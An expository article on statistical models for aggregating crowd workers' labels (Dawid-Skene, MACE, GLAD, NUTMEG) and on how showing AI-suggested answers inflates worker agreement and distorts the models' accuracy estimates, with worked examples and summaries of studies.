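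For example, the strict worker in the table answers "unsafe" on 37% of replies, made up of the 10% that are unsafe and 30% of the 90% that are safe. They are always right when they answer "safe", but a reply they call "unsafe" has a 27% chance of being unsafe (10 / 37), up from 10% before anyone looked. The remaining uncertainty can be measured by how often the requester would be wrong if they guessed each reply's class at random in line with these probabilities. With no worker, the guess would be wrong 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). With the strict worker's answers, it would be wrong 14.6% of the time, a 19% reduction. The worker with 80% accuracy on both classes reduces the error by 17%, the reversed worker by 39%, and the worker who always answers "safe" not at all. With more than two classes, the requester can also count some confusions as worse than others.

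The Dawid-Skene algorithm makes the same correction when it combines votes. Suppose three equally strict workers, who never miss an unsafe reply, judge a reply, and two answer "unsafe" and one "safe". The majority vote flags the reply, but the single "safe" proves that it is safe. If the workers' errors on safe replies are independent, the majority vote would wrongly flag 21.6% of safe replies, and only 2.7% would get three "unsafe" votes. *STABLEVAL* (2026) reports simulations in which majority voting's errors grew when the crowd mixed strict and lenient workers, while the Dawid-Skene model's errors stayed fairly stable.

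Real workers do have such biases. In *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2023) compared each worker's accuracy on the two classes in seven yes/no datasets with known answers. They shuffled the true classes 999 times to see how large a gap chance would produce. In all seven datasets, the real gap was too large to attribute to chance. The median worker's accuracy differed by 41 percentage points between photographs with and without a certain kind of bird, and by 6.5 points between positive and negative film reviews.

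### Effort, difficulty and short records

Later models change the error-rate table in three main ways. MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), which Hovy and colleagues proposed in 2013, adds an explicit chance that the worker isn't trying. On each item, the worker either gives the right answer, with probability *c*, or ignores the item and draws an answer from a personal habit, such as "usually safe". If *s*(l) is the chance that the habit produces answer *l*, the entries of the error-rate table are

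θ(k, l) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *s*(l) if *l* is the right answer, and (1 − *c*) × *s*(l) if it is not

With ten classes, MACE has 10 free parameters per worker instead of 90, so it can work with fewer labels. For yes/no items, sensitivity plus specificity minus one equals MACE's competence, *c*, so Raykar and Yu's score is *c*². For the confessed spammer in Phrase Detectives, MACE estimated a competence of 0.00 and a 99% probability of answering "new". It estimated a competence of 0.92 for the good player.

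The labels can't show that a worker "isn't trying". For the strict worker, *c* is 0.7 and the habit is to answer "unsafe", so MACE describes someone who judges 70% of replies perfectly and clicks "unsafe" on the rest without looking. A careful worker with a low threshold for danger has exactly the same table. MACE also can't represent the reversed worker, because *c* can't be negative. It poorly models a worker who often mistakes one class for one particular other, because it treats the mistake as a habit that applies to every class.

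GLAD, by Whitehill and colleagues (2009), allows for hard items. Goh and colleagues give its formula for the probability that a worker is right:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

Here α is the worker's ability and β is how easy the item is. A worker with α = 2 is right 88% of the time when β = 1, but only 55% of the time when β = 0.1. Accounting for item difficulty is fairer to a competent worker who was given hard items. It also relaxes the conditional independence assumption a little, since several workers can get the same hard item wrong without all being poor workers.

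However, GLAD gives each worker one ability for all classes. The worker who answers "safe" to everything is right on 90% of replies, which corresponds to an ability of about 2.2 on items with β = 1, while a careful worker who is right 80% of the time gets 1.4. The model also keeps β above zero, so it always treats an able worker as more likely to be right than wrong. If a misleading detail fools most of the good workers, GLAD will tend to accept their answer and lower its ability estimates for the few who answered correctly.

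Burrell and Schoenebeck's tests suggest that item difficulty matters only in some datasets. A model with both class-dependent errors and item difficulty fitted four of their seven datasets best, though the evidence was mixed for one of the four. The plain Dawid-Skene model fitted the other three best. No model that ignored the true class fitted any dataset best. Burrell and Schoenebeck also found few workers who were much better than the typical worker, except in the bird data, which limits how much a method can gain by looking for exceptional workers.

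Hierarchical models help with workers who have labelled only a few items. Like the imaginary labels in Stan's manual, they keep a short record from producing an extreme estimate. But they also estimate from the data how much accuracy varies across the crowd, and this determines how strongly they pull each worker's estimate towards the average. If the crowd averages 80% and the model gives this average as much weight as ten labels, a worker who got their first three labels wrong gets an estimate of 62% (8 / 13) instead of zero.

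This protects honest beginners from a few unlucky answers, but it also protects new spammers, and someone who keeps opening new accounts is protected each time. The method can also mislead if the crowd consists of two distinct groups, because few workers are then close to the average. In Phrase Detectives, for example, a handful of excellent players made most of the annotations, and a large number of much weaker players made the rest. The hierarchical version labelled 89% of phrases correctly there, compared with 94% for the ordinary Dawid-Skene model.

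### How well the estimates match real accuracy

Paun and colleagues compared six models on four datasets. They scored each worker by how often that worker's labels matched a model's inferred answers, then measured the correlation between this estimate and the worker's accuracy against expert answers. Their results for majority voting and four of the models were:

| Method | Word meanings | Whether one text implies another | Order of two events | Phrase Detectives |
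|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Hierarchical Dawid-Skene | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| MACE | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Item difficulty only | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.93 | – |

The choice of method barely matters for the order of events. It also barely matters for word meanings, where almost all workers were very accurate, provided the method models workers. It matters more in the other two columns, where the Dawid-Skene model and MACE clearly beat majority voting. These results are encouraging for a requester who wants to rank workers by accuracy, but the confessed spammers show that accuracy isn't the same as effort.

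Goh and colleagues, who work for Cleanlab, a company that sells data-checking software, tested whether an image classifier could improve the rankings of workers. Their method, CROWDLAB, scores workers by how often they agree with the consensus and by the probability a classifier assigns to their labels. On photographs from ten categories, CROWDLAB ranked workers better overall than Dawid-Skene or GLAD when each image had few labels. With about 50 labels per image, simple agreement worked about as well.

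The benchmark's ten categories were equally common, so workers couldn't score well by always choosing the same one. On the batch of mostly safe replies, CROWDLAB's score would be close to plain accuracy if the consensus and the classifier were good, so the worker who never looks at the replies would again score higher than the careful worker with 80% accuracy. Goh and colleagues also found that performance fell surprisingly little when they gave every worker the same weight. The weight given to the classifier and the number of labels per image mattered more.

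A single running score may be too crude. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, Beskorovainyi (2026) simulated workers who checked product labels. Weighting each vote by a reliability score barely improved on majority voting, while the Dawid-Skene model, which estimates each worker's full error rates, recovered the labels markedly better. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, and real crowds may behave differently.

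Requesters often use an even simpler rule. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, had eight workers label each post as for Brexit, against it or neither. The researchers noticed that some prolific workers were answering without reading, and removed anyone who matched the majority of the other seven on fewer than 25% of posts. Someone who picks one of the three labels at random will match about a third of the time, and someone who always answers "neither" will match on most posts, because most posts were neither. The rule therefore catches workers who usually disagree with the majority, but many who click at random and nearly all who always give the same answer would pass.

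Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, ran the most direct test of spammer detection. They considered 22 datasets and found only two that had kept the answers of identified spammers. One was DICES-350, in which 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations; its creators had marked 19 of them as spammers. The other was a survey of 207 MTurk workers about their job experience, 40 of whom had been marked as spammers. The researchers ranked the participants with three methods (MACE, average agreement with other workers, and an agreement-based system called CrowdTruth) and removed the lowest-ranked.

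On the survey, no method beat removing nobody, which classifies 81% of the workers correctly. On DICES-350, removing nobody classifies 85% correctly. MACE and average agreement did better there, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of the workers, and they did best when they removed 2% to 4%. Most of the spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's. Those who stood out varied their answers less than honest workers did, often giving nearly the same answer throughout.

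Tests with artificial spammers help explain the weak results. All three methods were good at detecting spammers who clicked at random. When the artificial spammers always gave the most common answer, the two agreement-based methods failed on both datasets. MACE found them all in DICES-350 but failed on the survey, probably because so many honest answers clustered around the same value. The labels identifying real spammers in both datasets came from other people's checks, so some may be wrong. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of workers based on labels alone. In DICES-350 that means at most six people, so at least 13 of the 19 spammers would remain.

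### When the minority is honest

In their standard form, all these models assume that each item has one right answer, but judgements of safety or offence often depend on the person judging. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that demographic groups differ systematically in what they treat as unsafe, and that a majority vote would suppress some views. If a model treats the majority view as the truth, someone who sincerely holds another view will look like a bad worker.

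The usual measures of data quality make the problem worse. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labelling, notes that a requester can raise a dataset's agreement score simply by removing the people who disagree. Fleisig and colleagues found that as their filters removed more workers, the average answer moved away from the average among honest workers. CrowdTruth in particular narrowed the range of opinion.

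Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, fitted the Dawid-Skene model to DICES-350 and to a larger companion set, DICES-990. In the fitted tables, workers answered "safe" on only 50% to 61% of the items the model classed as safe, and "unsafe" on 78% to 83% of those it classed as unsafe. These rates give a score between about 0.08 and 0.19 in Raykar and Yu's formula, well below the 0.36 of a worker who is right 80% of the time. Kohli's explanation is that the model treats legitimate disagreement about safe replies as incompetence.

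The model was also nearly certain even when workers were divided. It gave one answer a probability above 99% on 92% of the items in DICES-990 and on 98% in DICES-350. Rates like these can easily produce such confidence. Suppose workers answer "safe" on 55% of safe items and "unsafe" on 80% of unsafe ones, and five in six items are unsafe. If 20 workers split ten to ten, the model gives a 94% probability that the item is safe. Sparse data can't be the whole explanation, because almost everyone in DICES-350 had judged almost every item.

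How damaging this is depends on what the labels are for. Kohli compared the model's output with the raw split of opinion, which assumes that the requester wants that split. If the requester instead wants to know whether each reply breaks their detailed safety policy, a single answer per item makes sense, and a worker who applies a personal standard is making a mistake. Kohli acknowledges this and adds that the test covered only the basic model and yes/no labels.

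Workers who dissent don't necessarily look like spammers either. The strict worker above disagrees with the consensus on 27% of replies and still scores 0.49, because their answers depend on what they read. Bias correction lets the requester keep this worker, but it doesn't give their view equal standing, because it converts their "unsafe" into a 27% chance of "unsafe" by everyone else's standard.

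In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) extend MACE so that each item has one true answer for each group of workers, instead of one for everyone. A worker loses credit only for departing from their own group's answer. They tested it on simulated data with 150 workers, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and 500 items that each received five labels. They varied how often the groups disagreed and how much spam there was. NUTMEG's estimates of workers' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. It recovered the minority's answers less reliably than the majority's, since some items had too few minority workers to tell disagreement from spam.

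The simulated workers behaved exactly as NUTMEG assumes, with everyone in a group sharing one opinion, so the improvement may be smaller in practice. Someone who disagrees with their own group would still look like a spammer. Many datasets also have too few labels per item for any method like this to work. In the hate-speech data used in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), three workers judged each post, and a two-to-one split could mean a real difference in standards or one person misreading the post.

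NUTMEG also requires data on which group each worker belongs to. Ivey and colleagues suggest that a requester without this information could infer the groups from how people answer. But workers who all copy the same chatbot would also answer alike, so they could be mistaken for a group, and NUTMEG could then treat the chatbot's mistakes as that group's true opinion.

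## What workers do when a suggested answer is shown

Requesters often show workers a machine's answer because checking an answer seems quicker than producing one. The suggestion may appear as text beside the item or as a pre-ticked option on the form, and the worker keeps or changes it. The share of suggestions a worker keeps, which some researchers call the acceptance rate, is easy to count. To detect low effort, however, a requester needs to know the share of items on which the worker accepts the suggestion without judging the item. This is much harder to measure because an accepted suggestion looks the same in the record whether or not the worker judged the item.

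A suggestion can also sway a worker who does look at the item, because the first answer people see pulls their own judgement towards it. Psychologists call this anchoring. Over-reliance means trusting a suggestion more than it deserves. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measure over-reliance on the items where the suggestion is wrong. If workers who see the suggestion do worse on these items than unaided workers, they are relying on it too much.

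### How suggestions moved a crowd's labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested suggested answers on 410 Prolific workers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. The main task used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Workers read an excerpt and ticked whichever of 20 tags applied. Tags such as "employers" and "family and friends" marked influences on the speaker's health decisions. Five workers judged each excerpt. One group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw tags that GPT-4 had picked. The first of these saw a list headed "Suggested tags", the second saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and the third saw the tags already highlighted in the form.

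The researchers then checked how many of GPT-4's tags the crowd had also chosen, using three standards for what counts as the crowd's choice:

| Workers who had to choose the tag | No suggestions shown | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions, and the highlighted version produced the 38%. This figure measures unanimous agreement with GPT-4. Schroeder and colleagues define it in their appendix as the share of GPT-4's suggested tags that all five workers chose, averaged over the excerpts. In their results, they describe the rise from 8% to 38% as a rise in full agreement among the five workers, but the measure doesn't count their agreement if all five left a tag unticked or all chose a tag that GPT-4 had not suggested.

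The table also implies that, on average, workers chose between 65% and 78% of GPT-4's tags when they could see them, and between 30% and 54% when they couldn't. The average number of workers who chose a tag is the sum of the shares of tags chosen by at least one, two, three, four and five workers. The table omits the first two shares, but each must lie between the three-worker share and 100%, which gives the ranges above. Workers left many of the visible tags unchosen, but majority voting made the shift in the crowd's labels larger than the shift in individual workers' choices.

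This shift made GPT-4 look much better at the task. The researchers scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's tags that are right with the share of the right tags that it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 when the answer key was the unassisted crowd's majority vote, and 0.79 when the key came from workers who had seen its suggestions as text. Its tags were the same in both calculations. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, similarly scored 0.44 against the unassisted crowd and 0.79 against workers who had seen its suggestions.

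The suggestions could also change what a researcher would conclude from the labels. Without them, the crowd tagged 4 of the 200 excerpts as showing a speaker who based health decisions on data, compared with 19 when GPT-4's suggestions were shown as text.

The experiment used the unassisted crowd as its standard, so it can't show whether the labels got worse when they moved towards GPT-4. Some suggestions may have pointed workers to a theme they had missed. Others look doubtful. In one excerpt, a speaker praises a place for its children's activities and because "you get jobs" there. The suggested tag is "employers" as an influence on health decisions, but the speaker never mentions health decisions.

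The study found no sign that suggestions made workers stop reading altogether. Workers in all groups failed 11.6% of the questions that tested whether they understood the task, and the suggestions made no significant difference. However, the researchers chose these questions because almost everyone in a pilot agreed on the answers, so the questions would detect only serious inattention.

The suggestions didn't save time either. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), however, reports that total annotation time fell by about 65% when people checked a language model's tags. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*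 (2025) found only a small saving on a detailed analysis of sentence meaning, in which annotators edited much of the machine's work. A time saving could mean that the suggestions are easy to check or that workers have stopped checking them.

### When the suggestion is known to be wrong

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task with known answers. Each of their 2,784 participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions in a certain year "according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, including the errors. The first three were either all correct or all wrong. Only the other seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong. Accepting every suggestion would therefore score 43%, and flipping a coin would score 50%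 on average. Participants averaged about 67%.

Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong made no meaningful difference to how much participants trusted the rest. Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect either, perhaps because they were already trying hard or thought they were unlikely to win it.

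Making suggestions more work to reject had a clearer effect. Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, than the other half did. They were slightly more accurate, at 68% compared with 66%, but this difference disappeared in a regression that accounted for participants' characteristics and the time they spent.

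Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics. At least a week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more of the wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

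Participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category of emissions, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the reporting rules. Since most participants caught the simpler errors, those who missed the harder ones were probably not all accepting suggestions without checking them. On one table, the suggestion was right but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. A participant who accepted every suggestion without looking would have done better on this table than most of those who tried to check it.

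Response times did not help identify the mistakes, because participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether or not they judged its suggestion correctly. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the errors participants would have made on their own.

### When suggestions improve accuracy

In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck (a different Beck), Lee and colleagues (2021) found that suggestions clearly raised accuracy. They asked 21 students to decide whether tweets supported, opposed or merely mentioned measures against the pandemic, or were unrelated to them. Seven students worked without suggestions and were right 71% of the time on 60 tweets with expert labels. Another seven saw suggestions from a model that the researchers had trained on tweets labelled by experts, and were right 91%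 of the time. For the remaining seven, the model also learned from each student's own labels during the second half of the task, and they were right 83% of the time.

The students kept 72% to 73% of the fixed model's suggestions and 68% to 69% of the updated model's. These shares barely changed from the first half of the task to the second, so the students didn't seem to become less critical over time. In the fixed-model group, they changed "comment" to "unrelated" 99 times. Keywords seem to have triggered the model's "comment" suggestions, for example for a tweet about the "protective measures" that Naomi Campbell took on a trip, which had nothing to do with government policy.

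The gain in accuracy depended on unusually good suggestions. The 60 test tweets were among the 200 tweets the researchers had used to build the model, and the suggestions were right 97% of the time for the fixed-model group and 94% for the other. On expert-labelled tweets held back from training, the model was right only 68% of the time. A student who accepted every suggestion on the test tweets would have scored 97% or 94%, depending on the group, which is better than either group's average.

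One student averaged less than a second per tweet and accepted nearly every suggestion, while all the others took at least seven seconds. The researchers removed this student's labels, but the student would probably have ranked near the top if checked only on the 60 test tweets.

Newer experiments have tested suggestions on questions that are hard for the model too. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed Prolific workers GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, the workers' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. About two-thirds of the overall improvement therefore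 came from questions the model had answered correctly. Workers also anchored on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was right. On tedious questions, some used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it.

Showing workers evidence without a verdict may help more. Jain and colleagues asked Prolific workers whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. On 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker was unsure, unaided workers were right 69.3% of the time. Workers who saw the fact-checker's search results and quotations from its sources were right 73.3% of the time and showed no over-reliance.

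When workers also saw the fact-checker's verdict and reasoning, their accuracy rose to 86% where the verdict was right, but was significantly lower than that of unaided workers where it was wrong. Overall, this display did not significantly improve accuracy. In a later round, when the workers had more practice, the evidence no longer helped either, and the fullest display, which also gave the fact-checker's confidence, lowered their accuracy.

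### Three reasons for keeping a suggestion

A worker may keep a suggested answer because they judged the item and agree with it, because the suggestion swayed their honest judgement, or because they never looked at the item.

Suppose a batch consists of yes/no questions and the suggestions are right 90% of the time. Three workers could then produce these records:

| Worker | Right suggestions kept | Wrong suggestions kept | All suggestions kept |
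|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every item independently and is right 96% of the time | 96% | 4% | 87% |
| Judges every item and would be right 80% of the time alone, but gives way in half of all disagreements with the suggestion | 90% | 60% | 87% |
| Accepts half the suggestions without looking, judges the other items independently and is right on 80% of them | 90% | 60% | 87% |

All three workers keep 87% of the suggestions, so that figure doesn't measure effort. A requester who knew the right answers could identify the careful worker, who keeps very few wrong suggestions, and some requesters plant deliberately wrong ones for this reason. But even a complete answer key couldn't distinguish the anchored worker from the lazy one who skips half the items, because accepting the suggestion in half of all disagreements has the same effect on the answers as accepting half the suggestions without looking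 at the items. Both workers are right on 85% of the items, compared with 80% without suggestions, so the lazy worker is more accurate after skipping half the work.

To tell these two workers apart, the requester needs more than their final answers. Averaging less than a second per tweet was strong evidence against the German student, but a worker who waits before clicking would pass a timing check. The requester can also withhold the suggestion at first, as in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), where annotators saw the model's output only after recording their own first judgement. This keeps the suggestion from anchoring the first answer, and annotators can still benefit from it afterwards, since the model sometimes caught examples they had overlooked. It also lets the requester see who changed their answer. However, a worker who doesn't want to read the item can still enter a random first answer and then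 switch to the suggestion.

### Why higher agreement is no evidence of quality

Agreement among workers is evidence of accuracy only when they agree mainly because the answer is right. If they all see the same suggested answer, they can agree on it as easily when it is wrong as when it is right.

Without suggestions, two workers who are each right on 80% of yes/no items, with independent errors, would agree on 68% of the items. If both were shown suggestions that are right only 60% of the time, and each accepted 70% of them without checking them, their agreement would rise to 79% while their accuracy would fall to 66%.

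Agreement rose in the experiments as well. Among the German students, Fleiss' kappa (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement) was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.78 with suggestions from the fixed model. Accuracy on the test tweets rose too, because nearly all the suggestions there were right. Agreement on GPT-4's tags also rose sharply among the workers in New York's conversation data, but nothing showed that the tags were right. A requester who saw only the agreement couldn't tell these two cases apart, and a model that estimates workers' accuracy from their agreement can overestimate their skill when they agree because of the suggestions.

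## What the model infers when workers accept suggestions

How much the Dawid-Skene model overrates workers who share a suggestion depends on how many of them accept it, how often they do so and how accurate the suggestion is. The calculations below are illustrations, not experimental results. They assume yes/no items whose two answers are equally common, and enough items that random variation is negligible.

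### An extra term in the agreement

Suppose every worker sees the same suggestion, which is right with probability *q*. Its reliability, on the same scale from −1 to 1 as the workers', is

m = 2q − 1

On each item, worker *i* accepts the suggestion without judging the item with probability aᵢ, the worker's acceptance rate. Otherwise the worker ignores the suggestion and judges the item independently, with reliability hᵢ. The worker's overall reliability is a weighted average of the two:

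bᵢ = aᵢ × m + (1 − aᵢ) × hᵢ

If at least one of two workers judges an item independently, their errors on it are independent once we know the true answer. If both accept the suggestion, their answers are identical, so the product of the two answers is always 1. Independent errors would have given an average product of m². Both workers accept on a share aᵢ × aⱼ of the items, so their average product over all items is

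Cᵢⱼ = bᵢ × bⱼ + aᵢ × aⱼ × (1 − m²)

The first term is the agreement that comes from the two workers' accuracy. The second is the covariance between their errors. The Dawid-Skene model assumes this covariance is zero, so it attributes all agreement to accuracy, including any that comes from correlated errors.

The extra term contains the product of two acceptance rates, so a worker who accepts suggestions adds nothing to it unless a colleague also does. The term also shrinks as suggestions become more accurate, because its factor 1 − m² is 1 when they are right half the time, 0.64 at 80%, 0.19 at 95% and zero when they are always right. The formula also covers anchored workers who adopt the suggestion in a fixed share of the cases where they disagree with it, as long as each does so independently of the others.

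### Two accepters and one careful worker

In this example, the suggestion is right 80% of the time, so *m* = 0.6. Workers 1 and 2 accept it on every item. Worker 3 ignores it and is right 90% of the time, so their reliability is 0.8.

The two accepters always agree, so C₁₂ = 1. Each of them agrees with worker 3 on 74% of items, so C₁₃ and C₂₃ are both 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The three-worker formula then gives

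b₁² = C₁₂ × C₁₃ / C₂₃ = 1 × 0.48 / 0.48 = 1

b₃² = C₁₃ × C₂₃ / C₁₂ = 0.48 × 0.48 / 1 = 0.23

The model rates both accepters at 100% and the careful worker at 74%, which is how often the careful worker agrees with the machine. The model's inferred answers match the machine's suggestions on every item, so they are right 80% of the time. A requester who kept only the careful worker's answers would have answers that are right 90% of the time.

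Correct accuracy estimates would not fix the vote. If the accepters were right 80% of the time and the careful worker 90%, the usual weights would be 1.39 for each accepter and 2.20 for the careful worker. The two accepters' combined weight of 2.77 would still win every disagreement with the careful worker, because the weighted vote counts their answers as two pieces of evidence when the second is a copy of the first.

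All three estimates become correct if a second careful worker replaces one of the accepters. The accepter's average product with each careful worker is still 0.48, and the careful workers' average product with each other is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For the accepter, the formula gives 0.48 × 0.48 / 0.64 = 0.36, and the square root of that is a reliability of 0.6, or an accuracy of 80%. The same formula gives each careful worker an accuracy of 90%.

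The model's estimate for the lone accepter is correct, but it does not help a requester find low effort. The worker's answers are the machine's answers, so the model gives both the same rating. If the machine's suggestions were right 95% of the time, the accepter would score 95% and rank above both of the people who did the work.

### When the careful workers are in the majority

Whether three careful workers can correct for two accepters depends on which peak of the likelihood the algorithm finds. Suppose each careful worker is right 90% of the time and the suggestion is still right 80% of the time. If the model assigns each worker a single accuracy, EM started from the majority vote estimates about 85% for each accepter and 88% for each careful worker. It overrates the accepters by five points but still ranks the careful workers higher, and its inferred answers are right on 94.5% of items.

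The likelihood has a second peak, where the estimated accuracy is 100% for the accepters and 74% for the careful workers. The inferred answers there are the machine's, and only 80% of them are right. On 100 typical items, this peak's likelihood is millions of times that of the better solution, because workers who make independent errors almost never agree on everything. Running EM from many random starts and keeping the most likely result would therefore give the requester the worse answers. In this example, the likelihood favours the solution that follows the careful workers only when a fourth careful worker is added.

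*Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2023) shows the same weakness on real labels. The researchers added artificial workers, who answered every item, to four crowdsourced datasets, including the RTE data on whether one text implies another. In one version, each added worker chose labels independently at random. In the other, the added workers colluded by all giving the same randomly chosen label for each item. The researchers kept adding workers until the bad labels made up half of the total.

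Dawid-Skene and GLAD, which allows for hard items, performed well when the added workers clicked at random independently. When the added workers colluded, both models lost a lot of accuracy on all four datasets. Each colluder's answers were exactly as uninformative as a random clicker's, so the copying caused the loss of accuracy. On the yes/no datasets, the colluders are equivalent to the formula's accepters when the suggestion is right half the time.

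Ueda and colleagues reduced the damage by giving less weight to workers who answer many items. This works against colluders who answer everything when most other workers answer only a few items. It would not help against accepters who label as many items as everyone else, and it would also reduce the weight given to a diligent worker who labels a lot.

### When everyone accepts some suggestions

Few workers accept everything. Suppose instead that three workers would each be right 80% of the time on their own, the suggestion is also right 80% of the time, and all three have the same acceptance rate. Accepting suggestions then makes no difference to anyone's accuracy. It changes only how often they agree, and with it the model's estimate:

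| Acceptance rate | Two workers agree on | True accuracy | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 80% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 88% | 80% | 94% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 100% |

For the second row, the average product is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.52. Its square root is 0.72, which corresponds to an accuracy of 86%.

The six-point error does more harm to the model's confidence in individual answers. At an acceptance rate of 0.5, the three workers are unanimous on 64% of items. The model estimates that a unanimous answer has a 99.6% probability of being right, but the true figure is 93.1%. A requester who relied on the model would therefore get 69 wrong labels in every thousand unanimous ones instead of the expected four or so.

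Differences in how often workers accept suggestions also distort the comparison between them. If two of these workers accept 80% of suggestions and the third accepts none, all three are still right 80% of the time, but the model rates the first two at 94% and the third at 71%. A requester who dropped the lowest-rated worker would lose the only one who judged every item.

The requester could not detect the wrong estimates from the model's fit. Three workers of this kind give three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies, so the model can match the rates exactly. In these examples, it also reproduces the frequency of every pattern of answers. Labelling more items would make the estimates more precise without correcting them.

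### A test with four workers

A fourth worker makes it possible to catch some of these errors. If all four workers' errors are independent, each average product is the product of two reliabilities, and there are three ways to split four workers into two pairs. Each way uses every worker once, so all three must give the same number:

C₁₂ × C₃₄ = C₁₃ × C₂₄ = C₁₄ × C₂₃ = b₁ × b₂ × b₃ × b₄

If workers 1 and 2 accept every suggestion and workers 3 and 4 are careful, with the same accuracies as before, the first product is 1 × 0.64 = 0.64 and the other two are each 0.48 × 0.48 ≈ 0.23. The mismatch shows that the errors are not independent. The three-worker estimates contradict each other for the same reason. Worker 1's estimated accuracy is 100% when the formula uses workers 2 and 3, but 80% when it uses workers 3 and 4.

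*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) builds a method on this test. It uses covariances, which subtract the agreement that comes from each worker's general tendency to answer yes or no, so the test is valid even when one class is more common or workers are more accurate on one class.

Jaffe and colleagues prove that the test detects nothing if three or more of the four workers depend on the same source. With three accepters and one careful worker, for example, all three products are 0.48, and the labels look exactly like those of three perfect workers and one who is right 74% of the time.

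For workers who accept only some suggestions, the acceptance formula gives the size of the mismatch:

C₁₂ × C₃₄ − C₁₃ × C₂₄ = (1 − m²) × (b₁a₄ − a₁b₄) × (b₂a₃ − a₂b₃)

The other two comparisons have the same form. All three differences are zero whenever at least three of the four workers have the same ratio of acceptance rate to reliability. Four equally reliable workers who each accept half the suggestions therefore pass the test, even though the model overrates all of them. This failure matters because a requester who shows everyone the same suggestion in the same form may well get similar acceptance rates.

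The test also needs many shared items when workers accept only some of the suggestions. Suppose all four workers are right 80% of the time, and two of them accept half the suggestions. The products are then 0.19, 0.13 and 0.13. All four workers would have to label nearly 400 of the same items for a gap that size to reach two standard errors. Pairs of crowd workers often share only a handful of items, so a requester would usually have to pool results from a great many groups of four.

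### Why the labels cannot show who follows the truth

When the test does find a mismatch, it shows that some workers share errors. It leaves open which ones. In the example with two accepters and two careful workers, the requester sees workers 1 and 2 agree on every item, workers 3 and 4 agree on 82%, and every mixed pair agree on 74%. At least two accounts fit these figures:

| | First account | Second account |
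|---|---|---|
| Workers 1 and 2 | Accept every suggestion from a machine that is right 80% of the time | Judge every item and are always right |
| Workers 3 and 4 | Judge every item independently and are right 90% of the time | Copy a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, and each enters the opposite answer by mistake on 10% of items |
| Accuracy of workers 3 and 4 | 90% | 74% |

The two accounts differ only in which variable is the truth and which is the shared source, so they predict the same frequency for every possible pattern of answers. No statistical method that uses only the labels can choose between them, however many items it has. Intermediate accounts are also possible. For example, each pair of workers might depend on a separate source that is right about 89% of the time, in which case workers 1 and 2 are right on 89% of items and workers 3 and 4 on 81%.

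Adding more careful workers doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the labels look the same whether a large group agrees about the truth or copies one source with occasional errors. A requester who knows that fifty workers have never met might reasonably doubt that they copied, but that argument is weaker now that all fifty can consult the same chatbot. To settle the question, the requester needs something besides the labels, such as a few gold questions or a record of what the machine suggested.

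### Models that allow workers to share errors

Several models relax the independence assumption, and they help when their assumption about who follows the truth is right. The model of Jaffe and colleagues puts a layer of hidden sources between the truth and the workers. Each worker copies one source, with some errors. The sources are independent given the true answer, as the workers are in the original model. If each worker has a separate source, the two models are identical.

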